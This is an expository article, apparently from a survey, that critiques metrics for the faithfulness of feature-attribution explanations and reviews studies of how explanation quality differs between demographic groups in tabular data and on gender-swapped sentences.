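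Few developers would build such a detector by accident. The trick mainly threatens leaderboards where entrants supply both the model and the method, and is less of a threat to comparisons of two methods on one fixed model. But it proves that the score depends on how a model treats inputs that never occur in use, and honestly built models can differ in that too. So if model A has a higher average comprehensiveness than model B, A's explanations are not necessarily more faithful. Comprehensiveness can also never exceed f(x), so groups of sentences with less confident predictions have a lower maximum score, and comparisons between groups need the same caution.

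Researchers still use these metrics despite the criticisms. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) says they are widely recognised as "reliable and effective".

### Repairs and their costs

One repair is Remove and Retrain (ROAR), which Hooker and colleagues proposed in 2019. It deletes the top-ranked features from every training and test example, trains a new model on what is left, and measures how much accuracy falls. Because the new model is trained on inputs with gaps, its accuracy no longer falls just because the gaps are unfamiliar.

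Gevaert and colleagues left ROAR out of their comparison because it evaluates a retrained model, which can learn to use other parts of the input. Suppose a lender's model uses income, and another column contains the same information. An explanation that ranks income first is correct. After ROAR deletes income, the new model uses the other column and stays accurate, so the explanation gets a bad score. The new model can also learn the class from the shape of a deleted region. ROAR also takes a lot of computation, since testing six methods at five thresholds requires training 30 new models.

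According to Hsia and colleagues, Hase and colleagues suggested adding randomly masked copies of the examples to the original training data. The test then needs only one model, which has already been trained on masked examples. But a developer has to do this before training, so it does not help with a model that already exists.

A third option, EVAL-X, trains a separate evaluator on masked inputs and checks whether that evaluator can recover the label from the highlighted tokens. It is meant to catch systems that encode the label in their choice of tokens, for example by highlighting a full stop in every positive review and a comma in every negative one. Hsia and colleagues devised two simple schemes for encoding the label that still got optimal scores. Even when an explanation doesn't encode the label this way, EVAL-X measures whether the tokens justify the label, not why the original model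 chose it.

Zhao and Aletras avoid retraining by removing parts of tokens. A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, and their soft metrics set a random share of these numbers to zero:

xᵢ′ = xᵢ ⊙ eᵢ, where each entry of eᵢ is 1 with probability q and 0 otherwise

Here ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry, and q is the token's attribution aᵢ for soft sufficiency and 1 − aᵢ for soft comprehensiveness. A token with 1,000 numbers and an attribution of 0.8 therefore keeps about 800 of them for soft sufficiency and about 200 for soft comprehensiveness. The resulting probabilities go into the normalised formulas above. Every token's attribution affects the result, so there is no cut-off to choose.

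A partly erased token still matches no real word, so the out-of-distribution problem becomes milder at best. The random erasure also makes the results vary between runs. The metrics now depend on the scale of the attributions, too. By these formulas, an explanation that gives every token a score of 1 is perfect on both metrics, because every token is kept for soft sufficiency and erased for soft comprehensiveness. Users have to put all methods on a common scale first, and their choice of scale influences the ranking.

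### Testing the metrics

Zhao and Aletras compared the hard and soft versions using diagnosticity, which measures how often a metric gives a real attribution a better score than random numbers. They ran this test with five attribution methods on four text datasets.

| Metric | Real attribution scored better |
|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 39.4% |
| Soft comprehensiveness | 52.9% |
| Sufficiency | 34.9% |
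| Soft sufficiency | 46.2% |

The soft versions scored significantly higher than the hard ones, but only one of the four metrics exceeded 50%, the score a coin toss would give if there were no ties. The formula counts ties as failures, which may account for some of the shortfall. Any remaining shortfall means that either the metrics barely distinguish faithful attributions from random ones or the attributions were little better than random. The test cannot show which, because it assumes that real attributions are more faithful than random ones. DeepLIFT's rank also varied by metric, from highest of the five methods with soft comprehensiveness to second lowest with the hard version.

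Hedström, Bommer and their team built a toolkit called MetaQuantus that tests metrics without assuming which explanation is better. It looks for two failures. A metric should hardly react to noise too weak to change the model's prediction, and it should react strongly to a disturbance that does change it. The toolkit applies both kinds of disturbance to the input and, separately, to the model's weights. The overall score is the average of four numbers between 0 and 1:

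- how similar the metric's scores remain under weak noise, measured by the average p-value of a statistical test;
- how often an attribution method keeps its rank under weak noise;
- how different the metric's scores become under strong disturbance, measured as 1 minus the average p-value;
- how often the score gets worse under strong disturbance.

The table gives some of the results on ImageNet. Where there are two figures, one is for changes to the input and the other for changes to the weights.

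| Metric | What it checks | Overall | Rank kept under noise | Score worse after disruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel-flipping | Output as the top pixels disappear | 0.698 | 0.71, 0.72 | 0.57, 0.86 |
| Faithfulness correlation | Output drop against summed attributions | 0.480 | 0.34, 0.33 | 0.47, 0.55 |
| Parameter randomisation | Change in the map when weights are random | 0.697 | 0.97, 0.95 | 0.72, 0.54 |
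| Max-sensitivity | Change in the map when the input changes | 0.610 | 0.94, 0.92 | 0.45, 0.02 |
| Complexity | How spread out the scores are | 0.562 | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.23, 0.12 |
| Pointing game | Whether the top pixel lies on the object | 0.537 | 0.90, 0.94 | 0.20, 0.03 |

Faithfulness correlation removes random sets of pixels, S, and correlates the sum of the attributions, Σ aᵢ, over each set with the drop in the model's output, f(x) − f(x without S). Its ranking results of 0.34 and 0.33 are no better than chance, because the experiment used three attribution methods and a random reshuffle would leave a method's rank unchanged a third of the time. The pointing game, by contrast, can give a high score even after a disturbance has ruined the prediction, because almost any explanation hits an object that fills most of the picture.

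Hedström and colleagues observe that no metric performed optimally, but this is partly due to their formula. When noise has no systematic effect, p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1 and average about 0.5. A metric with perfect results on everything else would therefore score about 0.875 overall, unless the noise did not change its scores at all.

They also warn that reliability does not imply validity. A metric can respond consistently to noise and disruption and still measure the wrong thing. For example, parameter randomisation scored almost as high as pixel-flipping, although Binder and colleagues had shown that noisy maps easily pass the randomisation test. The published experiments covered only images, so they provide no direct evidence about comprehensiveness and sufficiency on text.

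### Results that do not carry over

Even a reliable metric may rank attribution methods differently on different datasets. Gevaert and colleagues scored more than a dozen methods on eight image datasets, using 256 correctly classified pictures from each. On ImageNet, DeepSHAP scored better than DeepLIFT on 60% to 80% of pictures by most metrics. On the small colour pictures of CIFAR-10, the two were much closer. On the handwritten digits of MNIST, DeepLIFT scored better on most pictures by almost every metric, although DeepSHAP takes much more computation.

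Pass-or-fail results also changed between datasets. XRAI, a method that scores regions of a picture, passed the parameter randomisation test on MNIST, the only dataset its developers had tried, but failed on others. Even within one dataset, rankings often changed from one picture to the next, including which method came first.

Gevaert and colleagues used a small network for the digits and two larger ones for the other pictures, so some of the reversals may be due to the models rather than the datasets. This makes no practical difference to a developer, because a new application usually brings both new data and a new model. The team recommends repeating the comparison for each application by choosing metrics in a small pilot study, discarding methods that fail parameter randomisation, and testing whether the rest beat random scores on the same inputs.

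### Language models as judges

*XAI-ARENA* (Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues, September 2026) used a language model to grade explanations. The team trained four kinds of model on tabular data and explained them with five methods, including SHAP and LIME. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 then rated each explanation from 1 to 7 on eight qualities, such as clarity, actionability and faithfulness, while taking the role of a developer, a data scientist, a manager or an end user. This produced 17,252 sets of ratings.

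GPT-5.4 rated faithfulness without being able to run the model, so it had no way to check whether an explanation was right. The prompt gave it the type of model, the name of the explanation method and the explanation itself. For explanations of a single case, the prompt also included the prediction and some feature values. The choice of explanation method accounted for about 87% of the variation in the faithfulness ratings, and SHAP got the highest average. Because the prompt named the method, SHAP's reputation may explain part of this result.

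The comparison with computed metrics supports that suspicion. Rated faithfulness had a correlation of −0.127 with a removal metric similar to pixel-flipping, where a positive value would have indicated agreement. Its correlation with the stability of the feature ranking under small input changes was 0.749. Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues acknowledge that this may partly reflect SHAP's higher values on both measures. A simple control would be to shuffle SHAP's scores among the features, keep the label "SHAP", and see whether the rating falls.

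The team also asked 48 people to rate explanations of one prediction about whether a customer would leave a telephone company. The language model's average ratings had a correlation of 0.693 with the people's, calculated across 32 pairs of averages, one for each combination of four explanations and eight qualities. The correlation could be high because both gave higher ratings for clarity than for actionability, whichever explanation they were rating. The correlations for single qualities ranged from 1.0 for simplicity to −0.894 for actionability, but each uses only four explanations. For faithfulness it was 0.8, and two random rankings of four items have a correlation at least that high one time in six. Like the language model, the participants could not see inside the model that made the prediction, so even perfect agreement with them would not establish that an explanation was faithful.

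Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues present their method as a supplement to human studies and computed metrics. It may be useful for screening out explanations that are hard to read. It currently provides only an informed reader's opinion of how faithful the explanation method being tested is.

### What a score entitles someone to say

The comprehensiveness of 0.35 in the opening example means only that deleting "wonderful" from this sentence lowers this classifier's probability by 0.35. To call the explanation good, a developer also needs to know what deleting other words does. If deleting random words lowers the probability by 0.05 on average, the explanation's drop is seven times as large. *Comparing Explanation Faithfulness between Multilingual and Monolingual Fine-tuned Language Models* (2024) reports ratios of this kind, in which values above 1 are better than random. The size of the drop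 still matters, because a drop of 0.02 against a random drop of 0.01 gives a ratio of 2 even though neither would affect a decision.

If one method has higher comprehensiveness scores than another over many inputs, and still does when the removed features are replaced in a different way, the developer can say that the higher-scoring method's top-ranked features have more influence on this model's output for this kind of data. The attribution values for those features could still be wrong, since comprehensiveness uses only their order and signs.

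A low comprehensiveness score does not necessarily mean the explanation is wrong. In a short sentence, the developer can check by deleting each word in turn. If deleting "film" lowers the probability by 0.60, the explanation put the wrong word first, at least as a ranking of which single deletion matters most. If no deletion lowers it by more than 0.02, every possible explanation would have scored badly at that cut-off, so the low score is due to the sentence and the model.

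## Explanation quality compared across groups in tabular data

Researchers usually report explanation quality as an average over a test set, and a good average can hide a group with poor explanations. Suppose a lender's explanations match its model for 97% of men and 77% of women. If nine in ten applicants are men, the average is 95%.

*Fairness via Explanation Quality* (Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2022) describes the possible harm with a hypothetical hospital, where a diagnostic model relies on irrelevant details such as the patient's postcode. The explanations reveal this for men, so doctors use their own judgement instead. But for women the explanations wrongly indicate that the model relies on fever and heart rate, so doctors trust it and misdiagnose more women.

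### Different reasons or worse explanations

Two kinds of difference between groups are easy to confuse. A feature may matter more to the model in one group than in another, which Chang and colleagues studied in 2023, or the explanations may describe the model less accurately for one group.

Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, illustrate a difference in importance with two loan applicants who are identical except for their group. Both get the loan, but the model penalises one more heavily for debt and rewards the other more for income. Attributions that show this difference are accurate for both applicants, because the unequal treatment is in the model. A method that gave both applicants the same scores would look fairer but would be wrong about at least one of them.

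Popoola and Sheppard call a model procedurally biased if its explanations differ between groups when all task-relevant features are equal. *Procedural Fairness via Group Counterfactual Explanation* (2026) tests a training method meant to reduce such differences. Their criterion applies to the model, whereas a test of the explanation method has to measure how well the explanations match the model in each group.

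### Two definitions of a fidelity gap

Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, measure this match for surrogates, which are simple models that imitate the original one. LIME's weighted linear model is a surrogate for the area around a single case. If B is the original model, E the surrogate and L a measure of agreement, then

fidelity = (1/N) · Σᵢ L(B(xᵢ), E(xᵢ))

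They define two gaps. The *maximum fidelity gap from average* is the overall fidelity minus the fidelity in the worst group. The *mean fidelity gap amongst subgroups* is the absolute difference in fidelity between two groups, averaged over all pairs of groups. In the lender example, the first gap is 95 − 77 = 18 percentage points and the second is 97 − 77 = 20. With only two groups, the first gap equals the second multiplied by the higher-fidelity group's share of the data, so it is small when the lower-fidelity group is large.

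The team also proved how surrogate errors affect an audit. An auditor might use the surrogate to estimate the model's demographic parity gap, which is the difference between two groups' average predictions:

gap in E = gap in B + (mean error in group 1 − mean error in group 0)

If the model approves 60% of men and 40% of women, and the surrogate overstates women's approval rate by 15 points, the auditor will find a gap of 5 points instead of 20. But a surrogate can be wrong about many individual women and still show the correct approval gap, because errors in opposite directions cancel.

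### Four datasets and four surrogates

Balagopalan and colleagues trained a logistic regression and a small neural network on each of four datasets, without giving the models the group column. They explained the models with LIME, SHAP and two surrogates for the whole dataset: a small decision tree and a generalised additive model (GAM), which adds up one curve per feature. The table gives the gap in LIME's fidelity between groups, in percentage points. Fidelity is the share of cases in which LIME's surrogate and the model make the same yes-or-no prediction.

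| Dataset | Prediction | People | Groups | Logistic regression | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Income above $50,000 | 48,842 | Sex | 2.4 | 20.6 |
| LSAC | Law student passes the bar exam | 20,427 | Race (five groups) | 1.5 | 12.2 |
| MIMIC | Patient dies in intensive care | 21,139 | Sex | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| Recidivism | Defendant reoffends | 6,150 | Race (two groups) | 0.3 | 2.4 |

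The largest gap from average was 21.4 points, for LIME explaining the neural network on LSAC. The GAM and the tree had gaps of 13.5 and 11.5 points on the same model. The paper's introduction mentions gaps between groups of up to 7%, which understates the gaps in its tables.

Men probably received the worse explanations on the Adult dataset. The group with worse explanations was 6.9 points from the average, about a third of the 20.6-point gap between the sexes, so it must make up about two thirds of the data, as men do. Balagopalan and colleagues note that the group with the worst explanations is not always the minority.

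The gap is much smaller on other measures. On Adult, the two groups differed by 3.0 points in AUROC and 0.8 points in mean error. AUROC is the chance that the surrogate scores a randomly chosen case that the model classifies as positive above one that it classifies as negative. LIME's surrogates therefore ranked people almost equally well in both groups, and many of the disagreements with the model probably came from scores that fell on the wrong side of the 0.5 cut-off.

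The tree had the opposite pattern on MIMIC. When it explained the logistic regression, the gap between the sexes was 1.2 points in accuracy and 8.1 in AUROC. But the logistic regression predicted death for only about 4% of patients, or about 85 people in the test set, so the AUROC for each sex depends on a few dozen cases.

SHAP showed no gaps when it used all the features, but this is weak evidence of its quality. Its scores satisfy completeness, so its surrogate always reproduces the prediction for the case being explained, even if it divides the credit wrongly among the features. When the team limited the explanations to fewer features, gaps appeared for SHAP and grew for LIME. This matters because developers often shorten explanations to make them readable.

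The team repeated each experiment five times and reported standard deviations, but these probably understate the uncertainty. The logistic regressions' accuracy barely varied between repetitions, which suggests the team used the same test set each time. The gaps could therefore change more with a different sample of people than the standard deviations indicate.

### Attempts to close the gaps

Balagopalan and colleagues tried to improve LIME with a robust training method called Just Train Twice. It fits LIME's linear model once, finds the altered copies of the input that this model misclassifies, and fits a new model with extra weight on them. This reduced the AUROC gaps for the neural networks on three of the four datasets, but not on Recidivism. On Adult, a gap of 1 to 2 points remained. The paper reports a significant improvement only for Adult, using a lenient threshold of p < 0.1.

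For the trees, copying cases from the smaller groups until all groups were the same size did not help on most datasets, and it substantially widened the gap for the logistic regression on MIMIC. Unequal group sizes are therefore unlikely to be the main cause.

They also changed the models being explained, training neural networks to give similar average predictions for each group. On LSAC, the tree's accuracy gap fell from 7.4 to 0.8 points, but the new network predicted that over 99% of students would pass, so a surrogate that always predicted "pass" would agree with it almost perfectly in every group. The AUROC gap rose from 5.8 to 7.0.

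### Four properties and 162 tests

Dai and colleagues, working at the same time as Balagopalan's team, tested more aspects of quality. They divided German Credit and Student Performance by sex, and COMPAS by race. On each dataset, they trained a logistic regression and a neural network with three hidden layers, then applied LIME, SHAP, Integrated Gradients, the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and MAPLE, which also fits local linear models. They tested four properties, including fidelity, which they measured in two ways. Each entry in the last two columns covers 18 tests, one for each method on each dataset.

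| Property | Measurement | Significant gaps, logistic regression | Significant gaps, neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity (known weights) | Share of the explanation's top five features that are also the model's top five | 2 | Not applicable |
| Fidelity (prediction gap) | Change in probability after small random changes to all features outside the top five | 4 | 7 |
| Stability | Change in the scores after small random changes to the input | 2 | 3 |
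| Consistency | Change in the scores between runs on the same input | 1 | 0 |
| Sparsity | Number of features with a score above 0.01 | 6 | 5 |

The team randomly split each dataset five times and computed each group's average for every split. They then compared one group's five averages with the other's using a Mann-Whitney U test, which is based on ranks. With only five averages per group, the p-value can't fall below about 0.008, even if every average in one group is higher than every average in the other.

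The team counted 30 of the 162 tests as significant at the 5% level, leaving out one sparsity test for which the paper prints a p-value of 0.016. If there were no real gaps, about five tests would be significant by chance. Thirty is well above that, though the tests are not independent because they share people and models. The paper mentions no correction for multiple testing, and no individual result would remain significant after a strict one.

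Dai and colleagues conclude that gaps are more likely when the model is complex and non-linear, but their counts support this only weakly. On the measures that apply to both kinds of model, 15 of 72 tests were significant for neural networks and 13 of 72 for logistic regressions, and most of the difference comes from the prediction gap. They also report wider fidelity gaps for neural networks, even where those gaps were not significant. The LIME results from Balagopalan and colleagues are stronger evidence, because the gap was larger for the neural network on all four datasets.

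On Adult, the decision tree had a larger accuracy gap for the logistic regression (4.5 points) than for the neural network (3.4 points), which complexity alone doesn't explain. A mismatch between the surrogate and the model fits both results better. LIME's surrogate is linear, so it suits a logistic regression, whereas a small tree has to approximate a sloping boundary with steps.

The two papers also rank the methods differently. In the tests by Dai and colleagues, Integrated Gradients had significant gaps most often (33% of tests), followed by SHAP (30%). LIME had them in 11%. In the other study, LIME had large gaps and SHAP had none. The measures differ so much that neither result shows which method treats groups more equally.

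### A gap the explanation did not cause

Dai and colleagues accept that a sparsity gap can be harmless, because a model may really use more features for one group. But they hold that a fidelity gap always indicates a problem with the explanation method, a claim that one of their own results contradicts.

For a logistic regression with weights w and predicted probability p, the plain gradient is p(1 − p) · w. The factor p(1 − p) is the same for every feature of a given person, so the gradient ranks the features in the same order for everyone. This is why the comparison with the known weights on German Credit showed no difference between men and women (p-value 1.0). The prediction gap differed significantly between them (p-value 0.032), even though the top five features were the same for both.

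The difference must therefore come from each group's predicted probabilities. If a feature has a weight of 1, raising it by 0.1 changes the probability by about 0.025 for an applicant with a predicted probability of 0.5, but by only 0.009 for an applicant at 0.9. A group with more borderline applicants gets a worse score however good its explanations are.

### Simulating the causes

Mhasawade, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation*, kept the explanation method fixed and changed the data. They used LIME throughout and tested four possible causes of a gap:

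- Under covariate shift, the training data lack part of the range of cases that occur in one group.
- Under concept shift, a feature is related to the outcome differently in each group.
- With an omitted variable, the model lacks a feature that affects the outcome.
- With an unequal sample size, one group has few training cases.

The simulation of covariate shift works as follows:

1. Create 20,000 people, half in group 0 and half in group 1. Each has a feature C, which follows a standard normal distribution, and a feature L, which rises with C and is 0.7 higher on average in group 1.
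2. Compute i = 0.5C − 1.5L + 0.5. The outcome is 1 with a probability of 0.9 if i is at least zero, and 0.1 otherwise. Group membership affects the outcome only through L.
3. Set 30% of the people aside for testing. From the training data, delete everyone in group 0 whose L is below a threshold, but keep such people in the test set.
4. Train a logistic regression and a neural network, each with and without group membership as an input.
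5. Run LIME on the test cases, using 1,000 altered copies of each. Calculate how often its surrogate agrees with the model in each group, and take the difference.

If someone has C = 0 and L below a third, their outcome is probably 1. The deletion therefore removes mostly people with an outcome of 1, and a model that has the group as an input can wrongly learn that this outcome is rare in group 0.

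When the training data covered only 20% of group 0's range of L, LIME's gap was 4.46 points for the neural network that had group membership as an input, compared with 0.18 when the data covered the full range. For the network without that input, the gap at 20% coverage was only 0.84 points, probably because the network could learn about low values of L from group 1. For the logistic regression that had group membership as an input, the gap fell from 2.2 points at 20% coverage to 0.08 at full coverage.

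Concept shift had the largest effect. In its strongest version, a one-unit increase in L raises i by 0.5 in group 1 and lowers it by 1.5 in group 0. LIME's gap was 5.92 points for the neural network that had group membership as an input and 27.63 for the one that did not. The second network could still partly infer the group from L, which differed greatly between the groups, and it probably learned a curve that bends from one rule to the other, which LIME's straight line can't follow.

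The fidelity gap between the two groups stayed below 0.6 points for the logistic regressions, even as the difference in their accuracy grew. LIME described these models well, but the models performed poorly for one group. A small fidelity gap therefore doesn't mean that a model works equally well for both groups.

The other causes mattered less. Omitting C produced a gap of up to about 1.6 points for the neural network. Varying group 0's share of the training data between 5% and 50% also produced gaps of at most 1.6 points, and made hardly any difference for models without group membership.

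### The same causes in the Adult data

Mhasawade and colleagues repeated the experiments on Adult as far as real data allow. They treated men as the disadvantaged group because income is harder to predict for them. The abstract reports findings consistent with the simulations for concept shift and omitted variables, but the results section describes opposite trends for both:

| Comparison for the neural network | Gap in the simulation | Gap on Adult |
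|---|---|---|
| Group membership included | 5.92 | 7.8 |
| Group membership left out | 27.63 | 6.7 |
| Other variable included (C or nationality) | 0.09 | 8.3 |
| Other variable left out | 1.55 | 7.0 |

Leaving out a relevant column increased the gap in the simulations and reduced it on the Adult dataset. Covariate shift, which the team created by removing men with long working hours from the training data, also had mixed effects. As the range of hours in the training data grew, the gap fell from 4.61 to 2.94 points for one of the two neural networks and rose from 0.50 to 2.93 for the other. Increasing men's share of the training data from 5% to 50% reduced the gaps for the logistic regressions, from 3.77 to 1.40 points in one case.

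Because of the mismatch, a developer can't predict from the simulations whether adding or removing a column will shrink a gap. The mismatch does not refute the simulations, though, because the researchers could not vary the concept shift in Adult. They could only detect that working hours relate to income differently for men and women, and they used a threshold of p ≤ 0.1, which is lenient for such a large dataset.

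The Adult experiments also partly replicate each other. Both teams found that LIME fits neural networks less well for one sex when sex is not an input, but the gap was 20.6 points in the 2022 study and 6.7 in the 2024 study. The networks differed in size, the later team balanced the sexes in the training data, and LIME used 5,000 altered copies per person in the earlier study and 1,000 in the later one. The evidence that a gap exists on Adult is therefore stronger than the evidence for its size.

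### Is the explanation method at fault?

In the covariate shift simulation, the gap between groups grew although LIME did not change. Deleting training rows changed the model, and LIME's linear approximation then fitted the model less well where members of group 0 lie. The larger gap does not show that LIME is biased against group 0, because LIME has no information about which group is disadvantaged.

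LIME is also partly responsible for the fidelity gap. Low fidelity is an error in the explanation even when the model is bad. The errors come from approximating a curved function with a straight line, and the data and the model determine who is affected. A developer could collect the missing data or use a more flexible explanation method, but a fidelity gap alone doesn't show which would work better.

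### Later comparisons

These three studies established the comparison between groups that Dhaini and colleagues applied to language models in 2025. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens, 2026) used tabular data to examine a later step, in which a language model turns SHAP scores into a written explanation for the person concerned. The study treated the SHAP scores as correct, without testing them, so it could count exactly how often the text contradicted them.

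The team trained a random forest on each of four datasets about credit, employment and education. Five language models then explained 100 unfavourable decisions from each dataset. The study found 19 significant group differences in faithfulness, none of them in explanations from the two most faithful models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1.

The clearest case came from a survey of Saudi employees. According to SHAP, one to five years' experience counted in an employee's favour, but GPT-4o mini presented it as a disadvantage in 37 of 39 cases. This much experience was more common among the women (53%) than the men (26%), so the model described the direction of the most important feature correctly for 37% of women and 70% of men.

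Younger employees were affected in the same way, with 34% correct, against 67% for older ones. To test whether the language model was reacting to age itself, the researchers relabelled the younger employees as older and changed nothing else. Relabelling lowered the share correct only slightly, from 34% to 32%, so the gap came from the employees' other characteristics, not the age label. The researchers could not tell these causes apart in the earlier comparisons of real men and women, because those groups differed in many columns at once.

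## Explanation quality compared on gender-swapped sentences

Text allows a cleaner comparison than tables of real people, because a researcher can change "she" to "he" in a sentence without changing anything else. Dhaini and colleagues built an open pipeline that explains a language model's prediction for both versions, scores the two explanations, and tests whether the scores differ by gender. They found significant differences in most of their experiments, even for models trained only on balanced data. Their results leave little doubt that the scores differ, but undermine some of their conclusions about why they differ and which gender they favour.

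### Pairs that differ only in gender

Most of the pairs come from GECO, a dataset that Wilming, Schulze and colleagues (2024) introduced in *GECOBench*. They took plot summaries from the Wikipedia pages of popular novels, because older novels tend to contain traditional gender roles. They kept sentences of up to 30 tokens with a human subject. Four annotators labelled the gendered words by hand, after GPT-4 proved inconsistent at recognising names and genders. The dataset has 1,610 sentences, each in a female and a male form. A later version adds a non-binary form with "they".

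GECO has two variants. GECO-ALL changes every gendered word, so "She touches the heart of her aunt" becomes "He touches the heart of his uncle". GECO-SUBJ changes only the words that refer to the subject, which gives "He touches the heart of his aunt". In both, the model has to classify the sentence by gender. GECO-SUBJ is harder because the model must ignore gendered words that don't refer to the subject, such as "aunt".

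Dhaini and colleagues wanted gender to influence the label, since a model could otherwise learn to ignore the only words that differ. They made a second set of pairs, Stereotypes, by prompting the chatbot Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The task is to decide whether a sentence expresses a stereotype about the gender it mentions. "As a woman CFO, she cut budgets ruthlessly" is labeled yes, and the same sentence about a man is labeled no. The team checked some pairs by hand and took the models' high accuracy as a sign that the task made sense. But TinyBERT, the smallest model, got every test sentence right, which could also mean that the sentences follow a few repeated patterns.

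The fourth dataset consists of COMPAS records written as text, such as "1 priors, score factor 0, under 45, under 25, Hispanic, male". It has no swapped pairs, because nobody knows whether a defendant of the other gender would have reoffended. Its 1,175 women and 4,997 men may therefore differ in ways other than gender, like the groups in the tabular studies.

### From a sentence to a verdict

The pipeline works as follows:

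1. Split the data into 80% for training and 20% for testing, and train the model on the task.
2. Explain each test prediction with six methods from the ferret library: the gradient, Integrated Gradients, versions of both that multiply the scores by the input, LIME and SHAP.
3. Score each explanation for comprehensiveness and sufficiency (each in a hard and a soft version), sparsity, concentration (the Gini index) and sensitivity.
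4. Collect the scores for male and female sentences in two lists and compare them with a Mann-Whitney U test. A difference with p ≤ 0.05 counts as significant.
5. For significant differences, compute the effect size (Cohen's d), where M stands for male and F for female sentences:

d = (mean_M − mean_F) / √((σ_M² + σ_F²) / 2)

6. Repeat the process five times for each model and dataset.

Evaluating one model on one dataset takes 40 to 60 minutes on a single graphics processor. Measuring sensitivity raises this to about ten hours, because each score requires a search for the worst-case change to the input.

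Suppose four female sentences score 0.30, 0.40, 0.50 and 0.60 on some metric, and their male versions score 0.28, 0.38, 0.48 and 0.58. The Mann-Whitney test compares every female score with every male score. The female score is higher in 10 of the 16 comparisons, which is too close to half to be significant with so few sentences. The effect size is about −0.15. A paired test would instead compare each sentence with its swapped version, and the female version scores higher in all four pairs. The pipeline discards this pairing in step 4, so it can miss small but consistent differences.

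A significance test can also detect differences too small to matter. GECO has 322 test sentences per gender, enough for an effect size of about 0.15 to be significant. Dhaini and colleagues call an effect of 0.2 or more considerable. If scores are normally distributed, an effect of 0.2 means that a randomly chosen score from the higher group exceeds one from the lower group about 56% of the time.

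### Gaps in most of the tests

The experiments cover five models: TinyBERT, BERT, GPT-2, RoBERTa-large and FairBERTa. Meta trained FairBERTa on text with altered gender words, such as "they" for "he", to make it treat the genders more alike. Of 5,040 tests, 72.4% found a significant gap, and 54.8% found one with an effect size of at least 0.2 in either direction. Chance alone would produce only about 250 significant results. (The counts in the tables add up to slightly less than the reported total, 69.7%.)

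Considerable gaps appeared in 60% of tests for Integrated Gradients multiplied by the input, 59% for SHAP, 57% for LIME, 51% for both the gradient and gradient × input, and 49% for plain Integrated Gradients. These figures are too similar to recommend one method over another. The methods differed clearly in one case, RoBERTa on GECO, where LIME and SHAP had significant gaps in sparsity or concentration in 39 of 40 tests, compared with 8 of 80 for the four gradient-based methods. The sentences and models were the same, so the choice of method evidently matters here.

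The table gives the share of significant tests for each dataset, calculated from the published counts for the pre-trained models.

| Dataset | What the model predicts | Influence of gender on the label | Significant gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GECO-ALL | Gender of the sentence | Gender is the label | 85% |
| GECO-SUBJ | Gender of the subject | Gender is the label | 81% |
| Stereotypes | Whether a stereotype fits the gender | Decides the label within each pair | 48% |
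| COMPAS | Whether a defendant reoffends | Weak | 55% |

Dhaini and colleagues conclude that gaps become less common as gender matters less to the task, from GECO to Stereotypes to COMPAS. Gaps are clearly less common on Stereotypes than on GECO, but they are more common on COMPAS than on Stereotypes. The difference between Stereotypes and COMPAS comes entirely from the soft metrics. On the other five metrics, both datasets have gaps in 61% of tests. Larger gaps fit the proposed order somewhat better. For concentration, 54% of tests on Stereotypes had an effect size of at least 0.2, compared with 38% on COMPAS.

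### Models trained from scratch

The gaps might arise because language models learn from text in which women and men appear in different roles. Dhaini and colleagues therefore trained BERT and GPT-2 from random weights on GECO alone. They call GECO unbiased because the two sentences in each pair differ only in their gendered words.

The new models had significant gaps in 83% of tests, compared with 84% for the pre-trained versions of the same two models. Gaps can therefore appear without pre-training on biased text. The total barely changed, but sensitivity gaps fell from 93% to 55% of tests and sparsity gaps rose from 45% to 76%. Pre-training seems to influence which gaps occur, even if it has little effect on how many there are.

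Dhaini and colleagues also argue that their pre-trained models performed similarly on male and female sentences after fine-tuning, so unequal predictions can't explain the gaps in explanation quality. This holds for GECO-ALL, where accuracy differed by at most half a percentage point. But on GECO-SUBJ, RoBERTa classified 89.5% of male sentences correctly and 97.3% of female ones, although the male figure varied considerably between runs. The published accuracy figures do not cover the models trained from scratch.

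The team states its conclusion more strongly in the introduction than in the results, and the weaker version fits the tables better. In the introduction, they write that the gaps are "mainly influenced by the explanation methods". In the results, they describe the methods as one contributor among several and report that which gender scores higher depends more on the model than on the method.

### A model that always gives the same answer

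Dhaini and colleagues suggest that larger models may have fewer gaps, mainly because RoBERTa, the largest of the five, had the fewest on COMPAS. The next table adds each model's performance on that task, assuming that the two rates the team reports are the shares of reoffenders and non-reoffenders that the model identified correctly.

| Model | Weights (millions) | Reoffenders identified | Non-reoffenders identified | Gaps on COMPAS | Gaps on Stereotypes |
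|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyBERT | 14 | 59.5% | 74.9% | 60% | 62% |
| GPT-2 | 124 | 59.0% | 73.5% | 69% | 50% |
| FairBERTa | 125 | 65.4% | 72.0% | 48% | 33% |
| BERT | 167 | 62.6% | 72.0% | 68% | 45% |
| RoBERTa | 355 | 0% | 100% | 29% | 50% |

In all five runs, RoBERTa apparently predicted that nobody would reoffend. If a model hardly responds to its input, removing words barely changes the output, so comprehensiveness and sufficiency are close to zero for both women and men. The low number of gaps would then reflect a failure to learn the task. This isn't certain, because RoBERTa's probabilities could have varied while staying below the cut-off for a "yes". But the other four models provide no evidence that gaps become rarer as models get larger.

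Stereotypes is a fairer test because RoBERTa seems to have learned that task in four of five runs. RoBERTa had a significant gap in half of the tests there, more often than the smaller BERT and FairBERTa. Only its sensitivity results support the claim about size, with gaps in 4 of 30 tests, compared with 10 to 30 for the other models.

FairBERTa had fewer gaps than BERT on three of the four datasets, which is weak evidence that altering gender words in the training text helps. The two models also differ in other ways.

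### When the favoured gender changes between runs

For GPT-2 and the gradient on GECO-ALL, all five runs had a significant gap in comprehensiveness. The average effect size was −0.52, which suggests higher scores for female sentences. But the standard deviation between runs was 3.28, so at least one run must have given male sentences higher scores. Five effect sizes with this average and no positive values can have a standard deviation of at most 1.2, which occurs when one is −2.6 and the other four are zero.

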